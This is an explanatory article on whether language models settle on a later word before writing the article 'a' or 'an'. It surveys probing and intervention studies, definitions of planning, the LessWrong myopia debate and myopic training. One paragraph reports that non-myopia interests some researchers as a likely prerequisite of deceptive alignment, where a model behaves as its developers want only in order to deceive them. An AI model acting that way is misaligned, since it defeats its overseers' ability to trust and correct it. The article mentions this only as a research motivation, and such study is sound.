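# Does a language model settle on a word before writing it? Lookahead and retrieval as explanations of output tokens

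## How a language model comes to write "a" or "an"

A large language model is a neural network that produces text from left to right, one small piece at a time. At each step it takes only the text so far as input and computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A program picks one piece, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. GPT, Claude and Llama all work this way, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

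The English indefinite article is "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, give "a university" and "an hour" as cases where the first letter suggests the wrong form. The correct article therefore depends on the next word, which a language model has not yet written when it writes the article. Models often get the article right anyway, either because learned associations lead directly from the prompt to "an" or because the computation that produces "an" already contains some representation of the next word. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside a model when it produces the article.

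In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models of the Qwen-3 family the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant". The prompt alone does not reliably produce an article, because many other words can follow "is", so Hanna and Ameisen put one worked example before it, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist." The example shows the model that an article and a noun should follow. It also contains an article, which matters slightly.

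### One step, at the word "is"

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin define as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words, often with a space attached. The model receives each token only as an entry number in a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries for Llama 3.1), so it has no direct access to the spelling or sound of "accountant". It can still learn which article goes with "accountant" because the two appear side by side many times in its training text. In the three small models at the centre of Kim and Lee's study, "a" and "an" are single tokens, so the model chooses between two vocabulary entries in one step.

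If each word is one token, the prompt has six positions, not counting the worked example. The model computes the article at the sixth position, which holds "is", because it computes each token at the position just before the one where the token appears.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table and combines it with information about the token's position. These lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list at every position, computes a change, and adds the change to the list. The list at one position after one layer is a hidden state. According to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and lists of 16,384 numbers, so the six-token prompt yields 756 hidden states.

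A layer has two main parts. One of them, the feedforward network, works on each position separately. The other is attention, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. In simplified form, attention at position $i$ computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$, the "value", is a list that the model derives from the hidden state at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $j$ receives. To get the weights, the model derives a "query" from position $i$ and a "key" from each position $j$, measures how well they match, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each layer does this many times in parallel, with different learned settings. Researchers call each of these parallel units an attention head.

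The condition $j \le i$ in the formula matters most here. It lets the hidden state at "is" draw on "financial" and "records", but prevents the hidden state at "records" from drawing on "is". No hidden state can draw on "accountant", because that word is not in the text. If the hidden state at "is" carries information about "accountant", the model must have computed it from the words already in the text.

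Attention can also work against the right answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe a type of attention head called an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. When a token occurs a second time, the head raises the probability of whatever followed it the first time. If the biologist sentence comes first, the model has already processed "is a" when it reaches the second "is". An induction head should then raise the probability of "a", and "an" has to end up more probable despite this.

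After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at "is" into one score for each vocabulary entry. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores $u$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{\sum_y e^{u_y}}$$

This is the next-token distribution. For the article, only a difference of scores counts, since dividing the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{P(\text{an})}{P(\text{a})} = e^{\,u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}}}$$

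If the score for "an" is 2 points higher than the score for "a", "an" is about 7.4 times as probable. Any process in the layers that raises both scores equally, such as one that detects that an article should come next, makes an article more likely but doesn't change how probable "an" is relative to "a".

The distribution covers single tokens. There is no entry for "an accountant" as a phrase, whose probability is instead a product:

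$$P(\text{an accountant} \mid \text{prompt}) = P(\text{an} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{accountant} \mid \text{prompt, an})$$

The model computes the first factor at "is" and the second only after "an" has been added to the text. (If the noun consists of several tokens, the second factor splits up in the same way.) The procedure itself therefore doesn't require the model to work out the noun before the article. Jurafsky and Martin note that hidden states in the early layers mostly represent the current token and those in the highest layers usually the following one. At "is", the hidden states would thus shift from representing "is" towards representing "an". Researchers decode and alter hidden states to test whether the layers in between also represent "accountant", two places ahead.

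The last part of the step, choosing a token, happens outside the network. Suppose "an" has probability 0.7, "a" has 0.2, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.1. When the program samples, it picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so about seven runs in ten continue with "an" and two in ten with "a". If the user sets a parameter called temperature to 0, the program always picks the most probable token. Every run then continues with "an", and the output doesn't show that "a" had a probability of 0.2.

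Sampling "a" does not have to lead to the error "a accountant". The model chooses the next word based on a text that now ends in "is a", and "bookkeeper" fits there. Correct agreement in the finished sentence is therefore weak evidence about which word influenced which, since the article and the noun constrain each other equally.

### What passes from one step to the next

The draw adds one token to the text and leaves no other record. The model's input for the next step is the old text plus "an".

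In practice, programs store the keys and values from each layer and position in a KV cache, and the next step reads them from there instead of recomputing them. Because attention only reaches backwards, appending "an" changes nothing at the earlier positions, so the stored numbers are the same ones that a fresh computation would give. A program could delete the whole cache and rebuild it from the text.

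The cache still matters for lookahead. If the hidden state at "is" represents "accountant", the keys and values computed from it stay available, and attention can use them one step later to help produce the noun. But the cache cannot hold a choice that the text leaves open. If the hidden state at "is" supports both "accountant" and "auditor", nothing in the process randomly selects one and stores it. The only random selection is of a token, which is then added to the text.

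The same text gives the same hidden states only up to small numerical noise. Services that run language models can return different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process requests in batches of varying size. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. This noise comes from server traffic and contains no record of a chosen word.

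Researchers can use games to demonstrate the consequences of having no separate memory. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, consider a chat model that hosts Hangman with only the visible conversation to go on. If the board shows three blanks followed by "net", the secret word could be "planet" or "magnet". When the player guesses "p", the correct reply is yes for "planet" and no for "magnet". But the model computes its reply from the conversation, which is identical in both cases, so its reply distribution is also identical and cannot be right for both. Models that write hidden reasoning before they answer have the same problem under the standard chat interface, which discards the reasoning between turns. When Baldelli and colleagues let a model keep that text, it could store the secret word there.

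The proof shows only that consistency must fail for some secret, which rules out holding on to an arbitrary choice. The same opening text could still lead the computation to the same word every time. A model that worked this way could host a consistent game of Hangman without storing the word, by arriving at "planet" afresh on each turn. Similarly, in the accountant example, nothing keeps the word between steps, but the text may lead the model to it again at each one.

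Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without naming it, then asked in separate runs whether the number was 1, 2, and so on, with 200 runs per question. If a model held one number in memory, its rates of answering yes would add up to 1 over the ten questions. For eleven of the 17, the total was within 0.05 of zero, because they answered no almost regardless of the number. Three had totals fairly near 1. But one of those three, a version of GPT-4o, had a total of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, which is hard to reconcile with holding one number in memory. A total of zero mostly reflects a habit of answering no, so the game illustrates the missing memory more than it proves it, and the models' architecture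 is stronger evidence.

### The article as a test case

Psychologists used "a" and "an" to study prediction in human readers well before anyone used them to study language models. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment, which DeLong, Urbach and Kutas published in 2005. Participants read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", which 86% of people continue with "a". After "a", 89% continue with "kite". If a reader's brain reacts to an unexpected "an" before any noun has appeared, the reader must have anticipated how the noun begins. The 2005 experiment reported such a reaction. Nieuwland and colleagues repeated it in nine laboratories with 334 people and found the expected effect at the nouns but no statistically significant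 one at the articles. These results don't show whether language models anticipate words, but the same design can be used to test them and has the same weaknesses.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a useful test of lookahead because the two words mean the same thing. With most pairs of words, the topic of a sentence could favour one regardless of what comes next, but a topic such as financial records gives no such reason to prefer "an". The result is also easy to measure, since there are only two forms to compare and the sound of the next word determines which is correct. The test requires looking ahead by only one word, about the minimum for such a test. A model that doesn't look ahead here is unlikely to do so over a whole line of verse.

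The first weakness is that "a" is the default. Far more English words begin with a consonant sound than with a vowel sound, and Kim and Lee found that the models they tested also favoured "a". In Hanna and Ameisen's test set, 353 of the 458 items call for "a", so a program that always wrote "a" would score 77%. A model could therefore write "a biologist" correctly without lookahead, so the informative items are those that call for "an".

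The other weakness is that the rule depends on the next word, which may not be the noun. In the two large collections of English that Nieuwland and colleagues consulted, a noun comes directly after "a" or "an" only 33% of the time. An adjective before the noun can change which form is correct. Both "a certified public accountant" and "an experienced bookkeeper" are good answers to the example prompt, so a model that writes "a" may have represented "accountant" all along, with "certified" in front of it. Spanish avoids this problem because "el" and "la" agree with the noun's gender regardless of the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen also built a test on that pair, and another on "is" and "are" in which the later word is a number the model must calculate by subtraction.

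## Stating the explanations so that they make different predictions

After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model can give "an" a high probability either by using a representation of "accountant" or by going straight from "financial records" to "an". Saying that the model wrote "an" because it was a likely continuation therefore doesn't distinguish lookahead from retrieval. The same is true of every token a model writes, apart from the occasional unlikely draw. The retrieval explanation has to claim more specifically that the model reached this probability without using a representation of any later word.

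### One probability, two ways to compute it

Some word has to follow "an", so the probability of "an" is the total probability of all the ways to go on from there:

$$P(\text{an} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_w P(\text{an}, w \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $w$ is the word directly after "an", so the sum covers "an accountant", "an auditor", "an experienced" and so on. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for every language model, whether or not the model computes anything like the right-hand side.

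A model could compute the left-hand side roughly as the right-hand side describes. It would represent the words that may come next, weight them by how well they fit the prompt, and add up the weights of those that begin with a vowel sound. It could also learn the total directly. If "an" often followed descriptions of people who handle financial records in the training text, training will have raised the probability of "an" after such descriptions, and the model can produce "an" without representing any noun that might follow.

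Some invented numbers show why the output alone can't separate the two. Suppose a model always continues the prompt with an indefinite article and a noun, with no adjective in between. Over many runs, the noun is "accountant" in 60% of cases, "bookkeeper" in 25%, "auditor" in 10% and "clerk" in 5%. Two of these nouns take "an", so "an" has a probability of 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, and "a" has the remaining 0.30. Once the program has drawn an article, the nouns that don't fit drop out and the others grow to fill the space:

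| Noun | Before the article | After "an" | After "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |
| bookkeeper | 0.25 | 0 | 0.83 |
| auditor | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
| clerk | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 |

The article is drawn at random outside the network, and the draw partly determines the noun. In this example, the uncertainty about the noun is 1.49 bits before the article is drawn (a fair coin toss has 1 bit) and 0.61 bits on average afterwards, a reduction of about 59%. Seeing the output "an accountant" therefore doesn't show that the model picked the noun first and then chose the article to match.

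Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, propose measuring the same effect in human readers by "Bayesian surprise", the amount by which a new word changes a reader's expectations about what is coming. They approximate it by the surprisal of the article, $-\log P(\text{article})$. In the invented example the two are exactly equal, at 0.51 bits for "an" and 1.74 bits for "a", because an article rules out some nouns and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Nieuwland and colleagues had found no significant graded effect at the articles in the data from nine laboratories. Yan and colleagues found one in the same data when they used surprisal instead of raw probability. Nieuwland and colleagues reply that this came from one of several exploratory re-analyses, and that the effect is small.

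The numbers change if an adjective can come before the noun. Suppose a quarter of the runs that end in "accountant" produce "a certified accountant". The probability of "an" then falls to 0.55, although "accountant" is as likely as before. After "a", the model goes on to write "accountant" one time in three.

### Six candidates

The distinction between lookahead and retrieval is too coarse to test. At least six explanations of the model's choice of article are worth separating, and some of them differ only in what they predict for one particular test.

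The least demanding explanation is that the model goes by the base rate alone. *Automated Postediting of Documents* (1994), a paper on programs that choose English articles, reports that in 40 megabytes of Wall Street Journal text, 28.2% of articles are "a", 4.6% are "an" and the rest are "the". "An" therefore makes up 14% of indefinite articles. A model that used only this base rate would give "an" a probability of 0.14 after every prompt that calls for an indefinite article. For "an" to reach 0.70, as in the invented example, its odds against "a" have to grow about fourteenfold, so something in the prompt has to add 2.7 points to the difference between their scores.

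A model could choose the right article through a direct association between the prompt and the article. It would have learned that "an" tends to follow descriptions of accountants, and the word "accountant" would not affect the choice. This works best for wordings close to the training text. For new wordings, the association would have to respond to the meaning of the description and be quite selective, since "Someone who lends money to customers is" should lead to "a banker". An internal state that responds to descriptions of accountants but not of bankers, and makes "an" more likely, is close to being a representation of "accountant".

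There is no sharp line between the two, but in practice a state that represents the later word should also respond when the word itself occurs in ordinary text, and should raise the probability of the word as well as of the article. Hanna and Ameisen use a similar test, counting a feature as relevant if it promotes the expected word or if the word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. Because either condition is enough, a feature for accounting in general could qualify through the second, even if it is active at "is" only because the prompt is about financial records.

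The model might also have stored "an accountant" as a single unit and written "an" as its first piece, much as it can write a long word that the tokenizer has split into pieces. Hanna and Ameisen reply that their models show the same kind of mechanism for "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. This shows that models don't always need a stored phrase, but they may still use one for "an accountant", which is a common phrase. Kim and Lee address the possibility more directly. Their models matched the article to invented tokens that had never occurred in any training text, which rules out a stored phrase. However, the invented token was part of a Chinese sentence that the model had to translate, so the model didn't have to come up with a word that was missing from the prompt.

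The hidden state at "is" may also represent "accountant" without affecting the choice of article. The representation may still help produce the noun one step later, or it may do nothing. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports representations with little or no effect in rhyming couplets. The coming rhyme could be read from the hidden state at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but replacing that hidden state had a substantial effect on the rhyme in only one of them.

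In the remaining two accounts, a later word influences the article. In one, the model represents several words with different weights, and each makes the article that fits it more likely. In the other, the model has committed to a single word. Yan and colleagues draw the same distinction for readers, between graded prediction over many candidates and all-or-nothing prediction of one or very few.

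Weighting and commitment can lead to different text. If the invented numbers are instead 0.40 for "accountant", 0.35 for "bookkeeper" and 0.25 for "clerk", "accountant" is still the most likely noun, but "a" has a probability of 0.60. At temperature 0, a model that adds up the weights writes "a bookkeeper", while a model that first settles on the most likely noun and then fits the article to it writes "an accountant". Since a model can't store a random choice of noun, its commitment has to follow from the text and be the same in every run. A committed model should therefore give "an" a probability near 1 whenever no adjective can come between the article and the noun. A split of 0.70 to 0.30 between the articles would be evidence against commitment.

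These accounts can be true together because the layers' contributions to the scores add up. The base rate can lower the score of "an" relative to "a" while a direct association and a represented word both raise it. In many cases, it makes sense to ask how much each contributes to the difference between the two scores.

Retrieval in the everyday sense is also compatible with lookahead. A model may retrieve the fact, learned in training, that people who handle financial records are accountants, and then use "accountant" to choose "an". The second step is lookahead, and the retrieval explanation, as defined here, applies only if that step is missing. Lookahead is likewise compatible with both memorisation and rule-like generalisation, the contrast that Kim and Lee investigate. A model may have memorised that "accountant" takes "an", or it may apply a rule based on the initial sound, which would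 also work for a new word. In both cases, the model's representation of a later word determines the article.

### What each candidate predicts

The table uses the accountant prompt without adjectives, unless a cell mentions one. "Forcing" means the experimenter writes the less expected article, here "a", and lets the model continue.

| Candidate | Article, seen from outside | Decoding at "is" | Changing the represented word at "is" | Forcing "a"; repeated runs | Longer distances |
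|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | "an" equally rare after every prompt | No later word needed | Article unchanged | Noun fits "a"; nouns vary | Earlier tokens show no adaptation to the later word |
| Direct association | Correct after familiar kinds of prompt, less so after new ones | No later word needed | Article unchanged | Noun fits "a"; nouns vary | Earlier tokens fit only where training linked them to the prompt |
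| Stored phrase | Correct for common nouns, not for new ones | Article and noun readable together | Article follows the new noun if the phrase is familiar | Another stored phrase, such as "a bookkeeper" | Adaptation only inside familiar phrases |
| Word represented but unused | Same as base rate or association | "accountant" readable | Article unchanged; noun may change | Noun may fit "a" or remain "accountant" | Later word readable early; tokens before it unchanged |
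| Several weighted words | P(an) equals the total weight of words that take "an" | Several nouns readable | P(an) shifts with each word, including the less likely ones | Mostly "bookkeeper"; nouns vary | Tokens before the end suit several endings |
| Commitment to one word | P(an) near 0 or 1 | One noun dominates | Article follows that noun; deleting others does nothing | "a certified accountant", or even "a accountant"; same noun in every run | Tokens before the end lead to one ending |

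A probe may decode a later word even under an explanation marked "no later word needed." The prompt nearly determines the noun, so a probe that can read "handles financial records" from the hidden state may learn to infer "accountant" itself. A successful probe is therefore compatible with every row, including the base rate. A failed probe is more informative, though it may have failed only because it was too simple or was applied to the wrong layer.

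Forcing the article to be "a" tests for a firm commitment to "accountant" but does little to separate the other explanations. If the model then writes "bookkeeper", that is evidence against the commitment but not against lookahead. A model with a direct association to "an" would also write "bookkeeper" after a forced "a".

Interventions on the represented word best distinguish the retrieval and lookahead explanations, and with weighted words the prediction is numerical. If an experimenter deletes "accountant" from the invented distribution and the other weights keep their proportions, "an" falls from 0.70 to 0.25, because only "auditor" still supports it. Deleting "auditor" instead lowers "an" only slightly, to 0.67. If the model has committed to "accountant", deleting "auditor" should make no difference. In a real intervention, deleting one feature may disturb others, but the direction and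 rough size of these changes would still be informative.

The stored phrase is harder to rule out this way. If the experimenter replaces "accountant" with "bookkeeper" and the article changes to "a", the model may have switched from one stored phrase to another. Nouns that rarely follow an article directly would make a better test. In the direct-effect account that Hanna and Ameisen discuss, a feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" only because the output patterns for the two tokens resemble each other, while some other part of the model raises both articles. This would still be lookahead under the definition used here, though very shallow, because a representation of the later word helps produce the article. Hanna and Ameisen regard it as a rival to planning and tested for it by holding all the other features fixed. The feature's influence on the article became much weaker,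 so most of that influence seems to pass through intermediate steps.

### What the published definitions count

Researchers who report "planning" in language models don't all define it the same way, which explains some apparent disagreements between their results. They differ first on whether a representation must affect the model's output to count as planning.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later "goal" tokens. A representation of "accountant" would qualify even if the model never used it. Hanna and Ameisen use the same term but would exclude an unused representation, because their first condition is that a representation must cause the model to write a specific word or concept at position $n+k$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $k$ is greater than 1. In the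 accountant example, "an" is at $n+1$ and "accountant" is at $n+2$, the shortest distance that the condition allows.

Hanna and Ameisen justify the stricter requirement with the examples of a model that always writes the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of either model's future tokens, but neither task requires planning. This is a convincing reason not to infer planning from a probe's success alone, and it applies equally to inferring that a later word influences an earlier one.

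Ma and Rui avoid the problem by using two terms. A hidden state contains a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the later word from it substantially better than from hidden states at other positions. A hidden state is a "causally active planning site" if replacing it with the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. The comparison with other positions is useful because it filters out information that is spread evenly over the whole text.

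A representation can help cause a later word without influencing the words before it. In an example from Hanna and Ameisen, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin". If deleting this representation stops the model from writing "Austin", then the representation helps cause that word and meets the first condition. But the model would very probably still write "is", because that word follows from the grammar of the sentence and would be the same for any US state.

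Hanna and Ameisen therefore add a second condition, backward planning, which requires the same representation to also cause the model to write a context that suits the later word. In the accountant example, it has to help produce "an". This condition rules out the base rate, the direct association and the unused representation. It doesn't require the model to have settled on one word, so several weighted words can satisfy it. Taken literally, it also allows the stored phrase and the direct effect, so Hanna and Ameisen need separate arguments against those.

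Maar and colleagues define backward planning in nearly the same way, as the use of planning representations to generate the tokens before the goal, and they give "an" before the answer "elephant" as an example. They call planning successful if the representation helps cause the goal token and if the intermediate tokens make that token more likely. For articles, the last requirement rules out almost nothing. In the invented example, "an" raises the probability of "accountant" from 0.60 to 0.86 even if the model chose "an" by direct association. The requirement rules out more in a line of verse, where many sequences of words would not make the rhyming word more likely.

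The test for a causally active site doesn't work well for articles either. Ma and Rui replace an entire hidden state. Replacing the one at "is" with the hidden state from a prompt about biologists would also remove everything else the original state contains about financial records. The article could therefore change under either direct association or lookahead. To distinguish between them, the intervention has to target only the represented word.

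*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter set of criteria. It applies them to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates a model's internal activity into components. A feature must meet two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, is that the later word ranks among the top tokens the feature would promote if the model read it out directly. The second, precursor influence, is that suppressing the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that token and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

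As written, these criteria exclude the accountant example. If suppressing "accountant" turned "an accountant" into "a bookkeeper", the next token would change and the later word would disappear. But the criteria also require an intermediate token to change, and there is none between "an" and "accountant". This seems to be a side effect of writing the criteria for longer passages such as verse and program code. Counting the article as an intermediate token, since it comes before the later word, would fix the problem. Without that change, a finding of "no planning" under these criteria can't be used to judge whether a model looks one word ahead.

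Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature for the later word has a causal effect only at the position just before that word. They also have a "can't say" class, which the other definitions lack. It covers interventions that turn the output into nonsense. It also covers later words that already occur in the prompt, because the model may be attending to the earlier occurrence. This second rule affects several of the tests discussed here. In a sample prompt from Hanna and Ameisen, there were 2 cats and 1 went away, so the answer "1" is already in the text. The invented tokens in Kim and Lee's translation test are also in the prompt. "Accountant" is a cleaner case because it does not occur in "Someone who handles financial records is".

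### Whether a one-word forecast is planning

Hanna and Ameisen introduce planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Their two conditions, however, test whether a representation of a later word has certain effects, not whether the model reasoned. An "accountant" feature that makes "an" more likely meets the conditions even if the model never compared ways of getting to "accountant" or treated the word as a goal. Kim and Lee, who study the same choice between "a" and "an", call it a "forecast" rather than planning.

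The broader use of "planning" has a precedent. Maar and colleagues point out that people plan ahead when they speak, even though their planning in general is limited, and suggest that language models could do something similarly simple. This answers one common objection, that a system which spends a constant amount of time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning, because fitting an article to a noun doesn't require principled reasoning. But the answer works only because "planning" here means something so simple, and evidence for planning in this sense is not evidence that a model can work out a sequence of steps.

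"Lookahead" also has a stronger sense. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) trains models to feed their hidden states back in for several steps before writing a token, with each step trained to predict one of the upcoming tokens. This improves their performance on mazes and Sudoku. An ordinary model choosing "an" makes only one pass through its layers, so anything it represents about "accountant" must come from that pass.

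The label "plan" fits worst if the model weights several words. Suppose it writes "an" because "accountant" and "auditor" both make that article more likely. Writing "an" doesn't select either noun, and the program may draw either one next. The model has computed an average over possible continuations. A plan for one word would require at least that the word stay the same when the article or the random draw changes.

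## Whether training gives a model reason to look ahead

Training a language model only to predict the next token doesn't rule out looking ahead, though people sometimes argue that it does. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text, is training of this kind. But it scores only the probabilities that come out of the last layer, not how the earlier layers compute them. One way to get the probability of "an" right is to represent a word likely to follow it, such as "accountant".

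### What the article alone is worth

Researchers call the score the loss. At each position it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose, as in the invented example, that "an" is right in 70% of cases and "a" in the other 30%. A model that gives "an" the probability $q$ then has an average loss at the article of

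$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

| Basis for the prediction | P(an) | Average loss at the article |
|---|---|---|
| An assumed base rate | 0.15 | 1.38 nats |
| The correct odds | 0.70 | 0.61 nats |
| Near-certainty about "accountant" | 0.99 | 1.39 nats |

Knowing the odds lowers the loss on the article by 0.77 nats compared with using the base rate, and the article comes before the noun. Forecasting the noun can therefore reduce the loss even if training scores only the next token.

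As the last row shows, a model that settles on "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of 0.99 does no better than one that ignores the prompt, because its loss is 4.6 nats each time the next word is "a". Pre-training therefore favours weighing several nouns over settling on one, unless the text allows only one.

None of this shows that a model looks ahead, because a direct association that gets the odds right also has a loss of 0.61. Lookahead may still be easier to learn across many prompts. To predict nouns, a model already has to learn which noun fits a description. If it also learns which article fits each noun, it can combine the two to predict the article for a description that never occurred in training. A model that relied on direct associations would have to learn them separately for each kind of description.

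The incentive to look ahead is also small. Over all text, a predictor that always gives "an" its correct base rate of 15% has an average loss of 0.42 nats per indefinite article, so perfect foresight could reduce the loss by at most that much. If 2% of tokens are indefinite articles, the reduction is less than 0.01 nats per token, while a small model such as GPT-2 has a loss of around 3 nats per token. A small model with limited capacity may therefore learn other things first, which would fit the finding that larger Qwen-3 models are better at writing "an".

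### Two meanings of "myopia"

Users of the web forum LessWrong argued over nearly the same example in late 2022, in response to a post by Murphy and Kinniment (2022), *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*. They call a model myopic if it generates the next token using whatever it has learned in order to lower the loss on that token alone. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on the next token to get a lower total loss over several tokens. They were interested in non-myopia because they think it is probably necessary for deceptive alignment, in which a model temporarily behaves as its developers want in order to deceive them.

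In the comments on the post, the writer Gwern objected that ordinary grammar already forces a model to consider later words, and tested GPT-3 with two prompts about a zoo. The first described a fierce orange predator from India. GPT-3 preferred "a", as "tiger" requires, and when Gwern forced "an", it continued with "Indian tiger". The second described a clever orange great ape from Indonesia. GPT-3 split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and wrote "orangutan" after either. Gwern had expected a strong preference for one article, and suggested that the nearly even split reflects how often people write "a orangutan".

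The rise from the 15% base rate to 45% multiplies the odds of "an" by more than four, so something in the prompt mattered. Gwern concluded that GPT-3 was inferring the animal's name, and argued that a model can't beat the base rate without knowing the next word. But a direct association between the prompt and "an" can beat it too. Gwern acknowledged in a footnote that the two prompts differ in many words, and that a phrase such as "clever great ape" might favour "an" through simple word statistics. To rule this out, Gwern suggested keeping the wording fixed and letting one arbitrary token at the start of the prompt determine whether the final word begins with a vowel.

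The replies mostly disputed what the observation showed, not the observation itself. Kinniment answered that a model can predict any number of later words and still be myopic, provided that all of this serves to lower the loss on the next token. In another reply, the post's writers granted that GPT-3 was probably inferring later words. But they argued that inferring "orangutan" helps to predict "an", and that GPT-3 showed no tendency to do worse on "an" in order to do better on "orangutan".

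The two sides were using different definitions. Gwern calls a model myopic if it represents nothing beyond the next token, while Murphy and Kinniment call it myopic, whatever it represents, if it never predicts the next token less well in order to predict later ones better. A model that writes "an" because it represents "accountant" is non-myopic by Gwern's definition and myopic by theirs. Only Gwern's definition helps decide between lookahead and retrieval, so a model being myopic by the other definition is not evidence for retrieval.

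Another commenter doubted that anything in a model that predicts well would meet the stricter definition. The usual loss is "proper", which means that a model minimises it by giving each token its true probability. The best prediction of "an" is then the same whether one counts the loss on that token or on the whole text, so predicting "an" less accurately could not lower the total loss. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, adds that the training text does not depend on what the model does. If the text says "a bookkeeper", giving "an" a high probability won't change the next word to "accountant".

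A model can still use some of the computation at one position to prepare for later tokens, because later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones. Since the model's capacity is limited, this may make its next prediction slightly worse. In the comments on janus's post, one participant argued that such trade-offs arise only from limits on capacity.

### The case that good guesses are enough

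A sceptic argued in 2023 that models may not need to look ahead. When a line of a poem ends in "true", the next line in the training text often ends in "you" and contains words that tend to come before "you". A model can learn to produce those words one at a time without representing the rhyme, and each one makes "you" more likely. The sceptic also doubted that looking ahead would lower the loss much, because a model has to assign a probability to every possible next token, and working out a handful of the vastly many continuations gives little information about those probabilities.

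The second point is weaker for articles than for most text. To choose between "a" and "an", the model needs only the total probability of possible next words that begin with a vowel sound, not whole continuations. A prompt about someone who handles financial records also leaves few likely nouns.

The sceptic also tested GPT-4 on two tasks that seem to require foresight. In one, GPT-4 had to turn 4 into 50 by arranging three functions: f, which squares a number, g, which adds 2, and h, which multiplies by 3. The right answer is g(h(f(4))), so the first function the model writes is the last one to apply. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(x))), although it could work out that this gives 196. When the prompt told it to try out several arrangements in writing first, it found the right one. In the other task, GPT-4 had to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", and it reliably failed, apparently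 because it treated "saw" as a verb.

These failures are evidence that GPT-4 did not search through several arrangements before writing its first token. We can infer much less from them about a case where the prompt leads straight to one likely word. The sceptic granted that a model might settle on a pair of rhymes or express a single concept over several tokens without being able to plan a whole thought.

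Later work supports both the doubt that models plan far ahead and the exception for single words. Hanna and Ameisen found that suppressing features for the upcoming word makes Qwen-3 models less likely to write "an" where it is correct, but they found little planning of this kind in rhyming couplets. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on hidden states from models' written reasoning and concluded that there, too, models plan precisely only a short way ahead.

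### Preparing for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why hidden states contain information about later tokens. One possibility is pre-caching, in which the model computes something useless for the next token in order to help with a later one. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the same computation that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

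In the accountant example, representing "accountant" at "records" does little to help the model predict the next token, "is", so it may be pre-caching. At "is", the same representation helps the model choose the next token, the article. If it also helps the model produce the noun afterward, it is a breadcrumb.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Training computes a gradient, which tells how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Imagine that each position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the token that the model predicts at position $j$. The full gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

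$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\;\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction, so they can teach a model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained models without the $j > i$ terms, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read everything computed at earlier ones, but their losses no longer affect how the model learns to do that earlier computation. The rise in loss compared with ordinary training, the "myopia gap", measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

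The first experiment used an artificial task that all but requires looking ahead. At each position the model receives a random number $x$, and at some later positions it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer model can easily compute each sine when its number arrives, but it struggles to compute ten at once. With ordinary training, the model almost solved the task. With myopic training, it did little or no better than always answering zero. This held even when the sum was required at only 1% of positions, so that about 90% of the sines were never needed. Multiplication gave a similar result. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, a small GPT-2 model reached 99% accuracy with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training.

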